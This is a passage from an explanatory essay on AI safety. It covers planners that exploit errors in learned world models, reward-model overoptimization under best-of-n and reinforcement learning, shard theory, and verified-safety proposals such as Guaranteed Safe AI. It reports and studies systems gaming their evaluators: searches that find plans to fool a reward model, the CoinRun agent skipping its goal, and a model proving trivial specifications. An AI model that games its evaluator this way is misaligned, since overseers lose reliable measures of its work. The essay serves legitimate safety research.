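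Comparing each plan's actions with its predicted states worked better. The researchers trained a small network to infer the total of the actions between two successive states. If a plan commands ten units of movement but its predicted states look like the result of five, the check penalizes the plan. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without changing the world model. It improved all seven planners that had lost many problems, though two of the gains were not statistically significant. But it didn't help most of the six that already worked well, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

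LeCun's design would also replan after acting, which helps a great deal. On Wall, replanning brought the success rate to 88% without the check and 89% with it. Part of the improvement comes from shorter searches, since the standard test with replanning stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse.

### Ranking plans and searching for them

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a planner that improves its actions in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the predicted cost. The planner had to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. During the first 10 steps of the search, the robot's actual error (its distance from the current subgoal in the learned representation) fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

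The researchers then tested whether the same world model could at least choose between finished plans. At each of 300 saved states, they ran eight plans from each of three sources: the long search, recordings of past movements, and a network trained to propose plans for a given goal. They compared the results with the model's predictions.

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | Model picks the best of eight | Actual error of the plan it picks |
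|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Trained network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

A random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model was useless for comparing the plans the search produced. It was best at ranking the recorded movements, but these were recorded without the current goal in mind, and even the plan it picked often ended far from the goal.

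Liu and colleagues explain the difference by writing the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, C_pred = C_true − ε. If ε is the same for every plan, the ranking is still correct. But a search can lower C_pred either by lowering C_true or by raising ε, and once C_true becomes difficult to lower, it can continue by raising ε. Even a small error can mislead the search if the error changes quickly with the actions.

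The paper's planner, CriticJEPA, therefore searches much less. The trained network proposes plans, and the world model picks the one with the best predicted result. This raised the success rate in the maze from 67.6% to 78.7%. The rate reached 89.1% when the planner also made five small improvements to each plan before choosing, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal. The whole process used about 1/26 as much computation as the long search.

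These gains come from giving more of the work to a learned component. The hard-coded search can do less damage when it only chooses among proposals, but the system's behavior then depends more on what the proposing network has learned. The penalty in CriticJEPA also resembles the one on unfamiliar plans that Byrnes considered. It helped in a maze where recorded movements already contained most of what the robot needed, so this result doesn't show whether the penalty would hinder a system that had to invent something.

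The planners in these two studies have no intrinsic cost or guardrail. They aim at a goal image, and when they fail, an agent ends up on the wrong side of a wall or a cube lands away from its target. In these failures the agent is still pursuing the right goal but relies on a wrong prediction, so they are not cases of goal misgeneralization. The results show that a fixed search can exploit a learned world model even when the goal is correct. An agent that misses its goal can often plan again, as on Wall, but replanning cannot undo harm such as a robot spilling hot tea on a child.

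## Search against a reward model, and two proposed remedies

The planners in the last two experiments had the right goal but exploited errors in their world models. A search can also exploit errors in the objective, and researchers have measured this most carefully in language models. They often use *best-of-n sampling*, one of the simplest hard-coded searches. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The evaluator is entirely learned, although the search takes only a few lines of code.

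Suppose the reward model has learned that people prefer longer answers, which was true of its training examples. This will do little harm if the model is used to pick from four answers, but if it is used to pick from 10,000, it may well select one that is far too long.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Measuring this requires a true score for every selected answer, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy until its own answers score well.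 With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n they calculated it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
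- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Roughly, a is the rate at which optimization improves the answers, and b is the rate at which the proxy's errors undo the improvement. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

To take an invented case, let a = 1 and b = 0.25. The true score under best-of-n is then d − 0.25d².

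| Answers (n) | Divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 148 answers. Ten answers achieve 83% of the possible gain. After the peak, the score falls slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The score would not return to zero until n reached about 24 million. These values of n are approximate because the divergence formula is an upper bound, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out.

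### Explicit search and learned policies

Whether the built-in search, best-of-n, does better or worse than the policy learned by reinforcement learning depends on how they are compared. As divergence from the original model grows, reinforcement learning both improves and spoils the answers more slowly than best-of-n does. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy and can move further away. Gao and colleagues conclude that divergence is a poor way to compare methods. The methods look much more alike when measured by the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy score to achieve the same true gain, but its true score peaks higher.

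So neither a hand-written search nor a learned policy avoids overoptimization. But best-of-n has an advantage for inner alignment because it leaves the network unchanged. It can pick a bad answer but cannot give the network a new goal, and developers can reduce n at any time. Reinforcement learning builds the proxy's errors into the policy, where they remain after the reward model is no longer used. Training the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

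Why the true score turns down is easiest to see in problems with right and wrong answers, which Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyzed. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When n is small, averages matter most, and right answers usually have the higher average. When n is large, extremes matter most, and the group with the wider spread of scores wins. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions and the wrong answers have the wider spread, they catch up at roughly

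n* = exp[ (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)² ],

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, they catch up at about 270,000 answers, but if it is 1.3, they catch up at about 260. A small change in the evaluator's errors can therefore make a very large difference to how much search is safe. In the real reward models that Yano and colleagues tested, wrong answers often had the wider spread.

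One obvious remedy is to stop searching before the true score starts to fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions the true score has at most one turning point as n grows, so developers who have some true scores can find the best n. Yano and colleagues estimate a stopping point from the reward model's scores alone. Their rule improved accuracy on problems where overoptimization occurred, but not on others. Another remedy, proposed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for an answer when that score is uncertain. On a set of school math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the version with the penalty kept improving.

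Developers could also try to improve the evaluator, but the amount of comparison data needed seems to grow quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. If we ignore the constants, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

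It is also hard to tell which evaluator is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the less accurate judges reached a higher peak rating from a larger learned judge. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the result resembles what happened on the Wall task, where the world model's error on held-out data had looked normal.

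Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that writing the objective by hand doesn't avoid these problems. They study agents that maximize a fixed score for outcomes, whether people wrote the score in code or a model learned it from data. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the designers put an impractically large amount of information into the score. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its capability does something useful. One condition is that most outcomes an arbitrary objective would favor are much worse than the present. That is plausible for an agent that can rearrange the world, but less so for one that can only choose among ten answers.

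### First remedy: do not search against an evaluator

Alex Turner thinks the mistake is to build an agent that maximizes an evaluator's score at all. In *shard theory*, which he helped develop, values are "shards", or influences on decisions that are built up by past rewards and activated by particular situations. A student might have one shard that favors hard work and activates in class, and another that favors video games and activates among friends. On this view, an agent can have values and make plans without maximizing any overall score.

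In 2022, Turner illustrated the argument with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could get the child to care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A child who cares about her judgment has a reason to look for behavior that would fool her, but a child who cares about the work doesn't, since fooling her would not get any work done.

A planner that searches for the plan its reward model rates highest is like the child who cares about the mother's judgment. Inner alignment usually aims to make the planner pursue that rating wholeheartedly. Turner argues that success would be harmful here, because the better the planner pursues the rating, the harder it looks for plans that fool the reward model. He is about 95% confident that developers will fail to train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence.

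Turner does not object to planning itself or to using rewards in training. Thinking of a few plans and choosing the one that feels best is different from searching for the plan that produces the strongest possible feeling. An agent that values hard work can also use that value to decide what to think about. In Turner's story, the child predicts that talking about a game before school will distract him in math class, so he makes an excuse and leaves his friends. A more capable agent could similarly avoid lines of thought that it expected to mislead it.

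The main reply in the comments was that developers still have to instill the right value. Suppose they want an agent to make diamonds, and during training they reward it for a picture of diamonds that they mistake for real ones. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds, and it would plan as hard to get pictures as another agent would to get a high rating. Similarly, a child who comes to value difficulty instead of learning might choose harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. To prevent such mistakes, developers need to evaluate behavior well during training, which is much the same problem as building a good reward model.

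Turner answers that values can be imperfect without being disastrous. Someone who loves white diamonds and someone who loves pink ones would both make diamonds, however intelligent they became. Weakening one shard changes what an agent does in some situations, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin an agent that searches every plan for the highest rating. The commenter accepts that values need not be perfect, but thinks a value for the wrong thing would still direct all of the agent's planning. An evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the agent can't find its errors, and it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

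The experiments support Turner's claim that searching hard against a fixed evaluator is dangerous. But the reward model's errors still shaped the policies that Gao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, even though those policies did not use the reward model when writing their answers. The CoinRun agent also learned to run past the coin without any built-in search. Removing the evaluator from the finished agent therefore does not remove errors that enter during training, which Turner's argument does not address. The claim that a roughly correct value would stay safe in a very capable agent rests mainly on analogies with people.

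### Second remedy: replace the learned evaluator

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping an evaluator but making it one that people can check. The proposal combines a mathematical world model, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the household robot that carries tea, the specification might be that the cup comes within half a meter of the child less than once in a million trips. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every way the world model allows the child to move.

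Unlike a reward, a specification can be completely satisfied, and Dalrymple and colleagues require this so that the system has no incentive to optimize further. The verifier can check a plan without information about how the system produced it, so it would reject a dangerous plan even from a network with the wrong goal. The method could thus limit the harm from a failure of inner alignment, though it does nothing to prevent one.

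The guarantee holds only if the world model and the specification are right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan of n steps that is safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this minimum is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. LeCun's argument against language models uses the same formula, although here it gives a minimum probability.

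Critics may object that the world is too complex to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, such as every way a person might plausibly behave. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Their boldest reply is that an AI system can only be dangerous if it can plan reliably in the real world, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows that such a model could exist, but not that people could check it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. Allowing for everything a person might do is safer, but the verifier might then reject almost every useful plan, perhaps including any plan for the robot to carry tea near a child who could run in any direction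 at any moment.

Specifying harm is at least as difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest narrower rules where possible, such as limits on collisions for a robot or on toxicity for a new drug. For broader concepts, they would allow a logical specification that contains learned parts, such as a network that recognizes injuries. But a search could then exploit that network's errors, as Byrnes fears it would with LeCun's cost function.

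Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, has developed a related design called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would only explain observations and estimate probabilities, weighing many theories by how well they fit the data. Developers could use it to check another system's plans and block those with too high a probability of harm. Suppose one theory has a weight of 90% and puts the risk of a plan at 0.1%, while another has a weight of 10% and puts it at 20%. The combined risk is about 2.1%, so a limit of 1% would block the plan, although the first theory alone would allow it. This would help against the failures on the Wall task, where the planner relied on a single wrong model. However, a neural network would have to approximate the weights, and a strong search might find plans whose risk it underestimates.

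### From the physical world to software

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme was meant to test the approach on physical systems, but ARIA has changed the plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the agency has also canceled the second phase of its work on physical applications and that the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. The original plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous models openly available, which turned out to be wrong. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still mentions the control of physical systems as a possible application.

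Software suits the method much better. In the 2025 interview that ARIA published, Dalrymple recalled that DARPA, a US military research agency, had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, but Dalrymple thinks AI may make such work faster and cheaper. At the time of the interview, the leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use. A proof could show, for example, that no input up to a certain size can crash the firewall with a memory error.

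All three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI are easier to supply here. The world model is a description of how the program runs, the specification is a precise statement about memory, and a small, trusted program can check the proof. In the same interview, Dalrymple noted that such a checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because the proof must cover every case. A model can search through millions of attempted proofs without the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found, because any attempt that passes proves the stated property.

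A proven statement can still be the wrong one. A program that is free of memory errors can still leak passwords, and a model that writes its own specifications could make its work easier by proving something trivial. People can notice such problems by reading a short specification, but they would find it much harder to notice what was missing from a specification of harm.
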